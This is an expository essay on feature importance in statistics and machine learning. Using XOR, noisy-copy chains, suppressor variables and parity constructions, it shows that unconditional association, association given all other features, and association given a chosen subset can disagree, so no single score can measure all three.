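# Three kinds of association between a feature and a target, and why one importance score cannot measure them all

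## The three questions, and the terms needed to ask them

In statistics and machine learning, feature importance is how much each input variable, or *feature*, matters for the quantity someone wants to predict or explain, called the *target*. Many methods give each feature a single number, its *importance score*. Because "important" can mean several things, a feature can rank high in one sense and have no importance in another, so sorting features by score does not give a ranking that holds in every sense.

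*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who has measured several biomarkers in each patient and knows which patients have a certain disease. The doctor may want to know whether a given marker is associated with the disease at all, perhaps as a clue to the biology. When ordering lab tests, the doctor may instead want to know whether the marker still improves the prediction once every other marker has been measured. And if the marker is expensive, the doctor may want to know whether a particular cheaper panel can replace it. A marker may be strongly associated with the disease and still add nothing to the prediction from a panel that already carries the same information.

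### Independence, with and without other features

We write X_1, …, X_p for the features and Y for the target. Their *joint distribution* gives the probability of every combination of values (or the probability density, for continuous quantities). For the doctor, it gives the share of patients in the whole population of interest with each combination of marker readings and diagnosis.

A feature X and the target Y are *independent* when p(x, y) = p(x) p(y) for all values x and y. Dividing both sides by p(x) gives p(y | x) = p(y), which is closer to the doctor's concern because it means that learning x does not change the probabilities for Y. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University give the example of a borrower's astrological sign, which does not change the probability that the borrower repays a loan. If the equation fails for even one pair of values, X and Y are *dependent*, or "associated",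 which means the same thing here.

*Conditional independence* is independence among cases with the same value of another variable Z. X and Y are independent given Z when p(y | x, z) = p(y | z) for every combination of values that can occur. For example, the expensive marker and disease are independent given the cheap panel if the marker does not change the odds of disease within any group of patients with identical panel readings.

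Now write X_-j for all the features except X_j, and X_G for a set G of other features that the analyst picks. The doctor's questions become these:

- *Unconditional association* (also marginal association): X_j and Y are dependent.
- *Association given all other features*: X_j and Y are dependent given X_-j.
- *Association given a chosen subset*: X_j and Y are dependent given X_G.

The *null* for an association is the statement that the association is absent. All three questions have the same form, since an empty G gives unconditional association and a G containing every other feature gives association given all other features. Their answers can still differ. With ten markers, each marker has 2⁹ = 512 possible sets G, and so 512 questions of this form.

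None of the three questions is causal. Whether lowering a marker with a drug would change the course of the disease depends on the effect of an intervention. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) therefore defines a separate null hypothesis for causal irrelevance, and proves that it coincides with the unconditional null when the feature's values come from a randomised experiment.

### Information in bits

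Dependence is a yes-or-no property, and it helps to have a measure of how much of it there is. The usual one starts from *entropy*, which quantifies uncertainty:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin certain to land heads has 0. The *conditional entropy* H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once X is known. The difference is the *mutual information*:

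I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

This is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. (For continuous variables entropy itself behaves oddly and can go below zero, but mutual information keeps both properties.)

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of a listener's sight, and a witness reports the result but gets it wrong one time in ten. Before the report, the listener has 1 bit of uncertainty. Afterward, the odds are 9 to 1 that the reported result is right, and the uncertainty is 0.469 bits, so the report carries 0.531 bits of information about the coin. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* gives the general formula for a fair coin seen through noise as one bit minus the entropy of the error.

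A second witness is as reliable as the first and errs independently of the first. On its own, the second report also provides 0.531 bits, but it provides less to a listener who has already heard the first. The two witnesses agree on 82% of tosses. When they agree, the chance that both are wrong is 0.01/0.82, or about 1.2%, which leaves 0.095 bits of uncertainty. On the other 18% they disagree, which leaves one full bit. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.258 bits, so the second report removes 0.469 − 0.258 = 0.211 bits.

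That last number is a *conditional mutual information*, written I(X; Y | Z), which is the information X carries about Y once Z is known. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z. If the second witness just repeated the first, the second report would still carry 0.531 bits on its own, but 0 bits given the first report.

By the chain rule of information theory, the two honest reports together carry 0.531 + 0.211 = 0.742 bits. In this example, knowing one report reduces what the other adds, but knowing more can also increase what a further variable offers. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes include a case, built from the exclusive-or of two coin tosses, where conditioning raises the mutual information from zero to one bit.

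I(X_j; Y) measures unconditional association, I(X_j; Y | X_-j) measures association given all other features, and I(X_j; Y | X_G) measures association given a chosen subset. Each quantity is zero exactly when its null hypothesis holds.

### Loss and the best possible prediction

In practice, most importance scores come from prediction errors rather than entropies. A *loss* is a penalty for a prediction, given the actual outcome. The *optimal predictor* is the one with the lowest expected loss over the joint distribution, so it depends on the choice of loss.

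Under squared loss, (y − f(x))², it is the *conditional mean* E[Y | X], the average of Y among cases that share the same features. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, derive this by splitting the expected loss of any predictor f in two:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²] + E[(Y − E[Y | X])²]

The choice of f affects only the first term, and f = E[Y | X] brings that term to zero.

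Cross-entropy loss applies to predictors that output a probability for each possible value of Y. The loss is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the value that occurred. The expected loss is again the sum of two parts. The first is the divergence between the predicted and true probabilities, which is zero only when they match, and the second is the conditional entropy H(Y | X), which no predictor can reduce. The optimal predictor is therefore the whole conditional distribution p(y | x), and its expected loss is H(Y | X).

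The *value function* v(S) of a set S of features is the drop in the lowest achievable expected loss when predictions can use the features in S instead of being constant. Under cross-entropy, v(S) = I(X_S; Y), and adding X_j to the set raises the value by I(X_j; Y | X_S). Under squared loss, v(S) is the variance of the conditional mean E[Y | X_S].

For the coin (heads = 1, tails = 0), the choice of loss hardly matters, because with only two outcomes the mean determines the whole distribution. The first witness's report reduces both the squared loss, from 0.25 to 0.09, and the cross-entropy, from 1 bit to 0.469.

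The choice of loss matters a good deal for richer targets. Suppose the target is a severity score, and half the patients have a low reading on some marker while half have a high one. Patients with a low reading score 49 or 51 with equal probability, and patients with a high reading score 40 or 60 with equal probability. The mean is 50 in both groups, so knowing the marker does not reduce squared loss. It does reduce cross-entropy by one bit, because it narrows four equally likely scores to two. The marker and severity are therefore dependent, but squared loss does not detect this dependence. Raskutti and colleagues state the general rule that if dropping a feature does not increase an optimal predictor's squared loss, the conditional mean does not depend on that feature, which is a weaker condition than conditional independence. A positive gain for optimal predictors under either loss does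 imply dependence.

### Facts about the data, about a model, and about a sample

Everything so far has been about the joint distribution. A fitted model is a different object, and questions about it can have different answers.

If two columns of the doctor's table are exact copies of each other, one model might use only the first and another only the second, with identical predictions for every patient. Whether the second column is used therefore depends on the model, but its association with the disease is the same whichever model the doctor fitted. When a prediction function does not use a feature at all, Raskutti and colleagues call this a *functional null*. They distinguish it from the statistical nulls, which concern the joint distribution.

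Both kinds of question are legitimate. Someone auditing a credit model before it goes live wants to know about that model. But *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) points out that a biologist looking for the genes behind a disease isn't interested in a particular linear model, since many models may represent the same underlying process equally well. The doctor's questions, like the biologist's, are about the underlying process.

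Covert and colleagues make the same distinction between *universal* predictive power, which is v(S) as defined above, and a *model-based* version, which takes one model trained on all the features and averages its predictions over the features not in S. The two are equal for every S when the model is optimal, for instance when it equals the conditional mean under squared loss. Real models are not optimal, so the two usually differ.

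The *population value* of a score, which is what it would equal with unlimited data and a perfect fit, also differs from the *estimate* computed from a finite table. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) treats importance as a population value, a summary of the true but unknown process behind the data, and warns that overly simple models can give misleading estimates of it.

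Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, measured both gaps in 200 simulated tables, each with 1,000 observations and 60 independent features, two of which influenced a yes-or-no outcome. For one of those two features, the population value was 0.0710, meaning that the lowest achievable squared error rises by that much when the feature is unavailable. The feature's importance was only 0.0571 to a linear model, which has the wrong shape for a yes-or-no outcome, and 0.0708 to a logistic model, which has the right shape here.

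A procedure that estimated the fitted linear model's own importance gave 0.0588 on average. Its intervals were meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, but they contained the linear model's value in 86.5% of the runs and the population value in only 58.5%. A second procedure used the same linear model to estimate the population value, and its average of 0.0619 fell between the linear model's value and the population value.

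The paper also explains where the first gap comes from. Under squared loss, a model's own importance for a feature equals the population value, plus the mean squared distance of the reduced model (the one without the feature) from its optimum, minus the mean squared distance of the full model from its optimum. A full model that fits badly therefore understates the feature's importance, and a reduced model that fits badly overstates it. More data will reduce the scatter, but it won't remove the error from using a linear model where a logistic one is needed.

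### Two meanings of "relevant"

One more word needs care, because writers on this topic use it in two ways.

In the first, a *relevant association* is an association given the subset that matters to the question. For the doctor considering a cheaper panel, the subset G is that panel. The relevant association is whatever association remains between the expensive marker and the target once the panel's readings are known, so it may change if the panel does.

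The other use is older. *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) applied four existing definitions of a relevant feature to one example with five features. One definition made all five relevant, and another made none relevant. The first required X_j to be dependent on the target *and the other features taken jointly*, so a feature could qualify just by correlating with another feature. The second required unconditional association with the target, so it missed features that are informative only in combination.

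Their remedy was to have two degrees of relevance. A feature X_i is *strongly relevant* if there are values x_i, y and s_i, where s_i assigns a value to every other feature and x_i and s_i can occur together, such that

p(Y = y | X_i = x_i, S_i = s_i) ≠ p(Y = y | S_i = s_i)

Strong relevance is the same as association given all other features. A feature is *weakly relevant* if it is not strongly relevant but the same inequality holds for some subset of the other features, possibly the empty one. A feature that is neither strongly nor weakly relevant is irrelevant.

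Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, rephrase this in terms of the optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable class. They call a feature strongly relevant if removing it alone makes that classifier perform worse. The two versions are not quite equivalent if "perform" means accuracy. A marker that moves the probability of disease from 0.6 to 0.7 satisfies the inequality and would change the cross-entropy, but the most probable diagnosis stays the same and so does the accuracy.

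Strong relevance also doesn't mean that a given learning algorithm should use the feature. Kohavi and John take three independent features, each equally likely to be true or false, and a target that is true when X_3 is true or when X_1 and X_2 are both true. All three features are strongly relevant. Yet for an algorithm that can only form "and" statements, the best rule is X_3 by itself, which is right 87.5% of the time, and adding either of the other features makes the rule less accurate.

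In the older usage, weak relevance requires only that a marker be informative given some subset of the other nine markers, out of 512 in the ten-marker case. It does not identify which subset. A weakly relevant marker may therefore add a great deal to the cheap panel or nothing, and the doctor has to ask about that panel specifically to find out.

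## How the three kinds of association come apart

A single joint distribution that has one kind of association but not another is enough to show that the first does not imply the second. The smallest examples need only two binary features and a binary target.

### Nothing alone, everything together

Let X_1 and X_2 be independent tosses of a fair coin, coded 0 and 1, and let Y be 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match. This rule is the *exclusive or*, or XOR, and we write it Y = X_1 ⊕ X_2. Four outcomes can occur:

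| X_1 | X_2 | Y | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

Y is 1 in one of the two rows with X_1 = 0 and in one of the two rows with X_1 = 1. So p(y | x_1) = 1/2 = p(y), and I(X_1; Y) = 0. When X_2 = 0, Y equals X_1, and when X_2 = 1, Y is the opposite of X_1. Either way, knowing X_1 removes the full bit of uncertainty about Y, so I(X_1; Y | X_2) = 1. X_1 therefore has no unconditional association with Y, but given all other features it has the strongest association possible with a binary target.

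The example still holds when Y is noisy. Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, flip Y with some probability p below one half. X_1 is still exactly independent of Y, but given X_2, it carries one bit minus the entropy of the flip about Y. For p = 0.1 that is 0.531 bits, the same amount as the single witness's report carries about the coin. Continuous features can behave this way too. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, scatter points around the four corners of a square and put diagonally opposite corners in the same class. Neither coordinate separates the classes at all on its own, but the two together separate them easily.

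Example 3.1 in Raskutti and colleagues is meant as a counterexample for the same purpose, but it fails as printed. X_1 is a fair coin, X_2 = X_1 ⊕ ε with ε a second fair coin, and Y = X_1. X_2 is independent of Y, but the counterexample works only if I(X_2; Y | X_1) is also positive, and it is zero because X_1 already determines Y. Setting Y = X_1 ⊕ X_2 corrects the example. Y then equals ε, so X_2 provides 0 bits about Y alone and 1 bit given X_1. The same paper uses this XOR target correctly shortly before Example 3.1, when discussing independent features.

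### Strong alone, nothing to add

Redundancy between features produces the opposite result. Ewald and colleagues take a standard normal X_1, set Y = X_1, and let X_2 be X_1 plus independent noise of variance 0.1. X_2 carries ½ log₂ 11 = 1.73 bits of information about Y by itself, but none given X_1.

A chain X_1 → X_2 → Y gives the same pattern without making the target identical to a feature. Suppose X_1 is a fair coin, X_2 copies X_1 with an error one time in ten, and Y copies X_2 with an independent error one time in ten. Y then differs from X_1 in 18% of cases, which gives I(X_1; Y) = 0.320 bits. Once X_2 is known, Y depends only on the second copying error, which is independent of X_1, so I(X_1; Y | X_2) = 0.

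Raskutti and colleagues use a chain without noise to separate causal from statistical questions. Intervening on the first variable changes the target, Y, but that variable adds nothing once the middle one is known. Without noise, however, the two variables are exact copies, so neither has an association with Y given the other. An analyst who dropped every feature that adds nothing to the rest would therefore drop both, even though each alone determines Y completely.

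This happens in ordinary data preparation. John and colleagues give the example of encoding a four-valued category, such as colour, as four yes-or-no columns. Any three of the columns determine the fourth, so no single column adds information to the other three, however much colour matters.

A feature can have a strong unconditional association with the target and still have no association with it once another feature is known. *MCIR* (2026), which proposes an importance measure for dependent features, builds a Gaussian proxy for an informative feature and then strengthens the link between the two. As the link strengthens, the proxy alone provides more information about the target, but at every setting it provides none beyond what the original feature already gives.

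Two features can also resemble each other without either being redundant. Guyon and Elisseeff draw two classes centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), with three different shapes of scatter around the centres. The three data sets look alike when each feature is viewed separately, and the spreads imply that either feature alone can classify about 84% of cases correctly. If the scatter is circular, using both features raises this to 92%, because averaging two noisy readings reduces the noise. The second feature adds almost nothing if the scatter stretches along the line between the two centres, but if it stretches across that line, using both features classifies almost every case correctly. The unconditional associations are the same in all three data sets, so they cannot determine how much one feature adds to the other.

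### Redundancy and synergy

*Redundancy* is information about Y that several features each carry, and *synergy* is information about Y that appears only when they are combined. One way to compare the two is the *interaction information*, I(X_1; Y) − I(X_1; Y | X_2). Boege (2025), in *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence*, notes that swapping any of the three variables leaves this difference unchanged. It is 0.320 bits for the noisy chain, where redundancy exceeds synergy, and −1 bit for XOR, where there is only synergy.

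Redundancy and synergy can cancel, so that a feature carries as much information about the target given a second feature as it does alone. Let A, B and C be independent fair coins, and let X_1 be the pair (A, B), X_2 the pair (A, C), and Y the pair (A, B ⊕ C). Alone, X_1 carries one bit about Y, namely A. Given X_2, which already supplies A, X_1 still carries one bit, but that bit is now B ⊕ C. The difference between the two amounts is zero, even though the information is entirely different.

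Geneticists have searched hardest for synergy in real data, because traits may depend on combinations of loci (positions in the genome). *GAMETES*, a program that simulates such data, distinguishes "pure" interactions, in which no locus has an effect by itself, from "strict" ones, in which a set of loci predicts the trait but no smaller combination does. XOR is both pure and strict. *Interaction models matter* searched rat and mouse data for interacting pairs. In the rats, more pairs reached significance with an XOR-shaped interaction than with the alternative "Cartesian" one, and only 16 pairs did so with both. This is evidence of XOR-like components, but a significant XOR term does not show that either locus is uninformative by itself.

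*When Does Synergy Help Active Feature Acquisition?* (2026) tested 351 pairs of clinical variables in intensive-care records from a cohort of 12,000 patients. The strongest synergy, between level of consciousness and blood oxygen, was statistically clear but came to only 0.0127 bits, about an eightieth of the synergy in XOR. Strong pairwise synergy may therefore be uncommon in clinical tables. Because the test covered only pairs, it could not rule out information that requires three variables together.

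### A shared effect

The same pattern as in XOR arises from a more familiar mechanism, the *collider*, a variable that two others both influence. Suppose X_1 and Y are unrelated but both affect X_2. Then X_1 alone doesn't help predict Y, but it does once X_2 is known, because X_1 accounts for some of the variation in X_2 that might otherwise be attributed to Y.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple version. With the paper's two features relabelled, Y is a signal equal to −1 or 1, X_1 is a disturbance unrelated to Y, and an instrument records X_2 = Y + X_1. X_1 alone is useless for predicting Y and X_2 alone predicts it imperfectly, but X_2 − X_1 is exactly Y. In a second version, both features contain Gaussian noise, and the two noise terms are correlated rather than identical. If the informative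 feature has a noise variance of 0.8, the best classifier that uses it alone is right 86.8% of the time. Adding the other feature, with a noise correlation of 0.8, raises accuracy to 96.9%.

A feature like X_1 is a *suppressor*, meaning that it improves predictions by cancelling irrelevant variation in another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a reading of 140 means something different at age 30 than at 75, and a good model will use age to correct for that.

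The equation Y = X_1 ⊕ X_2 can be rearranged as X_2 = X_1 ⊕ Y, and the collider and XOR examples have the same table of four outcomes. The probabilities therefore can't show which variable is the effect of the other two. Marx and colleagues point out more generally that when three variables are pairwise independent but jointly dependent, any of them could be the collider unless outside information rules it out.

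### Correlated XOR, and four verdicts on five features

In XOR, each feature has no association with the target on its own but has one given the other feature. A feature can also have no association with the target either on its own or given all the other features, yet have one given only some of them. The Correlated XOR problem, which John and colleagues used to test four definitions of relevance, contains such a feature.

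There are five binary features. X_1, X_2 and X_3 are independent fair coins, X_4 is the opposite of X_2, and X_5 is the opposite of X_3. That leaves eight equally likely cases. The target is Y = X_1 ⊕ X_2. The four definitions give these verdicts:

| A feature is relevant if … | Relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| it appears in every Boolean formula for the target | X_1 | X_2, X_3, X_4, X_5 |
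| it is associated with Y unconditionally | none | all five |
| it is associated with Y and the other features taken jointly | all five | none |
| it is associated with Y given all other features | X_1 | X_2, X_3, X_4, X_5 |

None of the definitions separates X_2 from X_3, even though a perfect prediction requires either X_2 or its mirror image X_4, and X_3 is a coin flip unrelated to the target. The difference appears only when conditioning on some, but not all, of the other features. X_2 carries 0 bits about Y alone, 1 bit given X_1, and 0 bits given both X_1 and X_4. Of the 16 subsets of the other four features, X_2 is associated with Y given exactly four, those that include X_1 and exclude X_4, while X_3 is associated with Y given none. By the paper's definitions, only X_1 has strong relevance. X_2 and its mirror image X_4 have weak relevance, and the other two features have none.

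### The same failures in a linear model

None of this depends on exotic targets. Take a linear model with two features,

Y = b_1 X_1 + b_2 X_2 + ε

in which X_1 and X_2 are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r, and the normal noise ε is independent of both. Dependence between normal variables is entirely a matter of covariance, so two short calculations settle the matter for X_1.

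Without conditioning, Cov(X_1, Y) = b_1 + r b_2, because X_1 contributes b_1 directly and r b_2 through its correlation with X_2. Given X_2, the part of X_1 that remains unexplained has variance 1 − r², and its covariance with Y is b_1 (1 − r²). As long as the features are not perfectly correlated, X_1 is therefore

- unconditionally associated with Y exactly when b_1 + r b_2 ≠ 0, and
- associated with Y given X_2 exactly when b_1 ≠ 0.

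Either of these conditions can hold without the other. In the *proxy case*, b_1 = 0, b_2 = 1 and r = 0.9. X_1 has no role in the equation but has a covariance of 0.9 with Y. In the *suppressor case*, b_1 = −0.6, b_2 = 1 and r = 0.6. X_1 has a sizeable coefficient, but its covariance with Y is −0.6 + 0.6 = 0.

The reductions in squared loss follow from the same formulas. X_1 alone reduces the loss by (b_1 + r b_2)², and adding X_1 to a model that already uses X_2 reduces it by b_1² (1 − r²). Swapping the subscripts gives the values for X_2.

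| Reduction in squared loss | Proxy case | Suppressor case |
|---|---|---|
| X_1 alone | 0.81 | 0 |
| X_1 added to X_2 | 0 | 0.2304 |
| X_2 alone | 1 | 0.4096 |
| X_2 added to X_1 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Both together | 1 | 0.64 |

None of these numbers depend on the noise variance, but the information in bits does. With a noise variance of 1, X_1 alone carries 0.37 bits in the proxy case, and X_1 given X_2 carries 0.15 bits in the suppressor case.

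Marx and colleagues retell Hesslow's 1976 example of this cancellation. Birth control pills directly raise the risk of thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. If the two effects balance exactly, thrombosis will be equally common among women who take the pill and women who do not, and only a comparison that takes pregnancy into account will reveal the pill's direct effect. This is the suppressor case with the sign of X_1 reversed.

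Coefficients drawn at random from a continuous range will almost surely not cancel exactly, but a near-cancellation can have much the same effect in practice. If b_1 is −0.5 instead of −0.6, X_1 reduces the loss by 0.01 alone and by 0.16 given X_2. A modest sample could easily miss the first reduction and find the second.

Marginal and conditional association can rank features differently. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, simulate Y = X_1 + X_2 + noise alongside three more features that play no role in the equation. In one setting, X_1 and X_2 have a correlation of 0.5, and every other pair of features has a correlation of 0.8. The correlation with Y is then 0.75 for X_1 and X_2, and 0.80 for each of the other three features. A random forest's built-in importance scores also rank those three highest. Yet given all other features,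 only X_1 and X_2 carry information about Y.

### All eight answers with three features

With a third feature, one can ask whether X_1 is associated with the target on its own, given X_2, and given both X_2 and X_3. Each answer can be yes or no, and all eight combinations occur.

Most of the examples are easiest to describe as causal graphs, which Marx and colleagues read using a rule called *d-separation*. A path between X_1 and Y is open, given some set of variables, if every collider on the path is in the set or has a descendant in it, and no other variable on the path is in the set. If no path is open, X_1 and Y are independent given that set. An open path normally means that they are dependent. *Faithfulness* is the assumption that it always does, and XOR and exact cancellation both violate it.

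In the table below, every variable is binary. A "noisy copy" is wrong one time in ten, all coins are fair, and any feature a row does not mention is an unrelated coin. The numbers are the amount of information, in bits, that X_1 carries about Y.

| Answers | How the data arise | Given nothing | Given X_2 | Given X_2 and X_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no, no, no | X_1 is isolated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| yes, no, no | X_1 → X_2 → Y, each arrow a noisy copy | 0.320 | 0 | 0 |
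| no, yes, no | X_1 → X_2 ← X_3 → Y, with X_2 = X_1 ⊕ X_3 and Y a noisy copy of X_3 | 0 | 0.531 | 0 |
| no, no, yes | Y = X_1 ⊕ X_2 ⊕ X_3 (three-bit parity) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| yes, yes, no | X_1 → X_3 → Y, each arrow a noisy copy | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0 |
| yes, no, yes | X_1 → X_2 → Y as in the second row, plus X_3 = X_1 ⊕ Y | 0.320 | 0 | 0.258 |
| no, yes, yes | Y = X_1 ⊕ X_2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| yes, yes, yes | X_1 → Y, a noisy copy | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |

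In a plausible medical example of the "no, yes, no" row, X_3 is a gene variant that raises both the risk of a disease and the level of a marker X_2, and X_1 is age, which shifts the marker but not the risk. Age alone doesn't help a doctor predict the disease. It helps the doctor interpret the marker, but adds nothing once the genetic test result is known, because the marker was informative only as a proxy for the gene. A study that tested age only by itself and given all the other features would find no association in either test.

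In the "yes, no, yes" row, X_1 is associated with Y on its own but adds no information about Y once X_2 is known. Conditioning on X_3 as well restores the association, because X_3 is a common effect of X_1 and Y and conditioning on it opens a second path between them.

*Parity* extends XOR to more bits, giving 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1. With three-bit parity, Y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 when any one or two of the features are known, and only all three together determine it. The same pattern holds for any number of bits, so checking every pair of features, or every triple, cannot rule out an association that needs one more feature.

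### Any pattern can occur

The eight examples do not prove that the answers are independent of one another in general. The table omits a fourth question, whether X_1 is associated with Y given X_3 alone, and the number of possible conditioning sets doubles with each added feature. But parity and copying are enough to build any pattern of answers. For any feature X_j, and any assignment of yes or no to every set S of the other features, there is a joint distribution in which X_j is associated with Y given X_S exactly when the answer for S is yes.

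The first case is a pattern whose only "yes" is for a set K. Let Y and the features in K be independent fair coins, let X_j be the parity of Y and all the features in K, and let every remaining feature be a copy of Y. Let S be any set of features that excludes X_j.

- If S contains a feature from outside K, that feature is a copy of Y. There is no uncertainty left for X_j to reduce, so I(X_j; Y | X_S) = 0.
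- If S lies inside K but is missing at least one member, the missing coin enters the parity and is independent of Y and X_S. X_j is therefore a fair coin whatever the values of Y and X_S, and again I(X_j; Y | X_S) = 0.
- If S = K, everything in the parity except Y is fixed. X_j then determines Y, and I(X_j; Y | X_S) = 1.

So X_j is associated with Y given K but not given any other set. When K is empty, X_j and all the other features are copies of Y, and X_j is associated with Y only when no other feature is given.

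For a pattern with several "yes" answers, let F be the collection of sets that should get one. Build a separate block of variables, as above, for each K in F, and make the blocks independent of one another. Then let the final Y be the list of the Ys from all the blocks, and define each final feature in the same way. Entropies of independent parts add up, so the conditional information does too:

I(X_j; Y | X_S) = Σ_{K ∈ F} I(X_j^K; Y^K | X_S^K)

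where the superscript marks a variable's part in block K. Each term on the right is 1 if K = S and 0 otherwise. The total is therefore 1 bit when S belongs to F and 0 when it does not, which is the pattern we wanted. (If F is empty, an unrelated coin serves as X_j.) Boege, Bolt and Studený (2024), in *Self-adhesivity in lattices of abstract conditional independence models*, prove the joining step for discrete variables in general: a conditional independence holds for two independent blocks joined in this way exactly when it holds in both.

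Suppose we want X_1 to be associated with Y given nothing and given both X_2 and X_3, but not given either one alone. Two blocks are enough. In the first, X_1, X_2 and X_3 all copy Y. In the second, X_1 is the parity of Y, X_2 and X_3. Given X_2 alone, X_1 adds no information about Y in the first block, because X_2 is already a copy of Y, or in the second, because X_3 is unknown.

One can choose not only which values of I(X_j; Y | X_S) are zero but also how large the others are, by assigning any non-negative number to each set S and constructing data with exactly those values. If X_j's part of a block is blank with probability 1 − q, independently of everything else, that block contributes q bits instead of 1. Repeating blocks provides amounts above one bit.

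For ten markers there are 512 sets, and so 2^512 possible patterns of answers for any one marker. The construction rules out a universal rule that deduces the answer for one set from the answers for others, so any rule that does this must rest on an assumption about the data. The construction does not suggest that all these patterns are equally likely in practice, and no laboratory marker looks like a list of parities.

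The freedom also belongs to one feature at a time. Answers for several features constrain one another, since by the chain rule

I(X_1; Y) + I(X_2; Y | X_1) = I(X_2; Y) + I(X_1; Y | X_2)

Both sides equal the information in the pair, so if both terms on one side are zero, both terms on the other are zero too. With two features there are four such quantities and 16 ways to mark each as zero or positive. This constraint excludes six, and the other ten all occur. *Duality in Graphical Models* (2013) notes that for larger systems, no finite list of such rules can capture every constraint that probability theory imposes.

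### When one answer settles another

If all the remaining markers are *jointly* independent of Y given a panel X_G, then each one is always independent of Y given the panel, even after the doctor adds any of the others to it. Checking the markers one at a time is not enough to establish joint independence, because two that are each independent of Y given the panel may still predict Y together through an XOR.

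With the exact copies above, neither feature was associated with Y given the other, although the pair determined Y. Boege surveys conditions that rule out this problem. The simplest is that every combination of values has a positive probability. If all three variables are binary, the problem can arise only when each feature is an exact function of the other.

The XOR problem, in which neither feature alone is associated with Y but the pair is, can occur even when every combination of values has positive probability, as all eight do in the noisy XOR. Boege notes that a joint normal distribution rules it out, because if each feature alone is independent of Y, so is every combination of features. Suppressors can still occur under a joint normal distribution, but only alongside a feature that has some association with Y on its own. In the suppressor case of the linear model, that feature is X_2,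 which alone reduced the loss by 0.41.

The next condition concerns a single feature. Suppose X_j is independent of all the other features taken together. Then Raskutti and colleagues prove that if X_j is independent of Y given all of them, it is also unconditionally independent of Y. The chain rule gives a slightly stronger result. Since I(X_j; X_S) = 0 for every set S of other features,

I(X_j; Y | X_S) = I(X_j; Y, X_S)

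and the right-hand side can only grow as S gains members. The information that X_j carries about Y is therefore smallest given nothing and largest given everything. A "no" given all other features means "no" for every subset, and a "yes" for any subset means "yes" given all of them. Only four rows of the table of eight remain possible: the two in which all the answers agree, "no, no, yes", and "no, yes, yes".

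The reverse inference fails, because the features in XOR are independent and still show nothing unconditionally. Raskutti and colleagues say that it needs a further assumption of no interaction. One version that works is additivity. Let all the features be mutually independent, and let

Y = f_1(X_1) + … + f_p(X_p) + ε

with noise ε independent of the features. Given any set S, what X_j does is shift the distribution of Y by f_j(X_j), while the remaining terms have a distribution that does not depend on X_j. No probability distribution stays the same after a non-zero shift. So X_j is independent of Y given X_S only if f_j is constant, and in that case it is independent of Y given every set. All three kinds of association are then present together or absent together. For a yes-or-no target, the same conclusion holds if the effects add up on the log-odds scale, because averaging over the other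 features preserves the order of the probabilities.

Both assumptions are necessary. The kinds of association can disagree in the linear suppressor case, which is additive but has correlated features, and in XOR, which has independent features but is not additive. When both assumptions hold, the kinds of association agree on whether X_j matters, though not always on how much. If Y = X_1 + X_2 + ε, with three independent standard normal terms, knowing X_1 reduces squared loss by 1 whether or not X_2 is known. But X_1 carries 0.29 bits of information about Y on its own and 0.5 bits given X_2, because removing the variation due to X_2 makes the effect of X_1 easier to detect.

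## Why one score cannot carry all three answers

One score is not enough to tell which kinds of association X_j has, unless the features are independent and their effects add up, or some similar assumption holds. Ewald and colleagues state that no importance score gives insight into two types of association at once. They illustrate this with XOR and a noisy copy but do not prove it formally. The proof is short once "insight" is defined exactly.

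### The argument and its reach

We can treat a score for X_j as a rule that assigns one number to each joint distribution of the features and the target. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish the null that a method *targets*, which is the one its designers had in mind, from the null that it *identifies*, which holds exactly when the method's population value is zero.

Suppose that some score identifies both the unconditional null and the null given all other features. The score is then zero exactly when X_j and Y are independent, and also exactly when they are independent given the other features, so the two nulls must hold for the same distributions. In XOR, however, X_1 is independent of Y but not independent of Y given X_2, so no such score exists.

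The argument holds for any loss, any model and any way of computing the score, and it also covers every other pair of nulls. For any two different sets of features, the parity-and-copy construction yields data in which X_j is associated with Y given one set but independent of Y given the other. With ten markers, each marker has 512 nulls, so a score can identify at most one of them.

Many of the guarantees that Ewald and colleagues prove hold in only one direction: a non-zero score implies an association, but a zero score does not rule one out. One score can have two one-way guarantees. For example, the smaller of I(X_j; Y) and I(X_j; Y | X_-j) is positive only if both associations are present, and their sum is zero only if both are absent. But no score can be non-zero only for features with an unconditional association and zero only for features with no association given the rest. Such a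 score would be non-zero for every feature associated with Y given the rest, so each of those features would also need an unconditional association. XOR is again a counterexample. If the two associations swap roles, two features that are identical copies of Y are a counterexample.

There are three ways around this limitation. The obvious one is to report several scores, using I(X_j; Y) to measure the feature's association with the target on its own and I(X_j; Y | X_-j) to measure its association given the other features.

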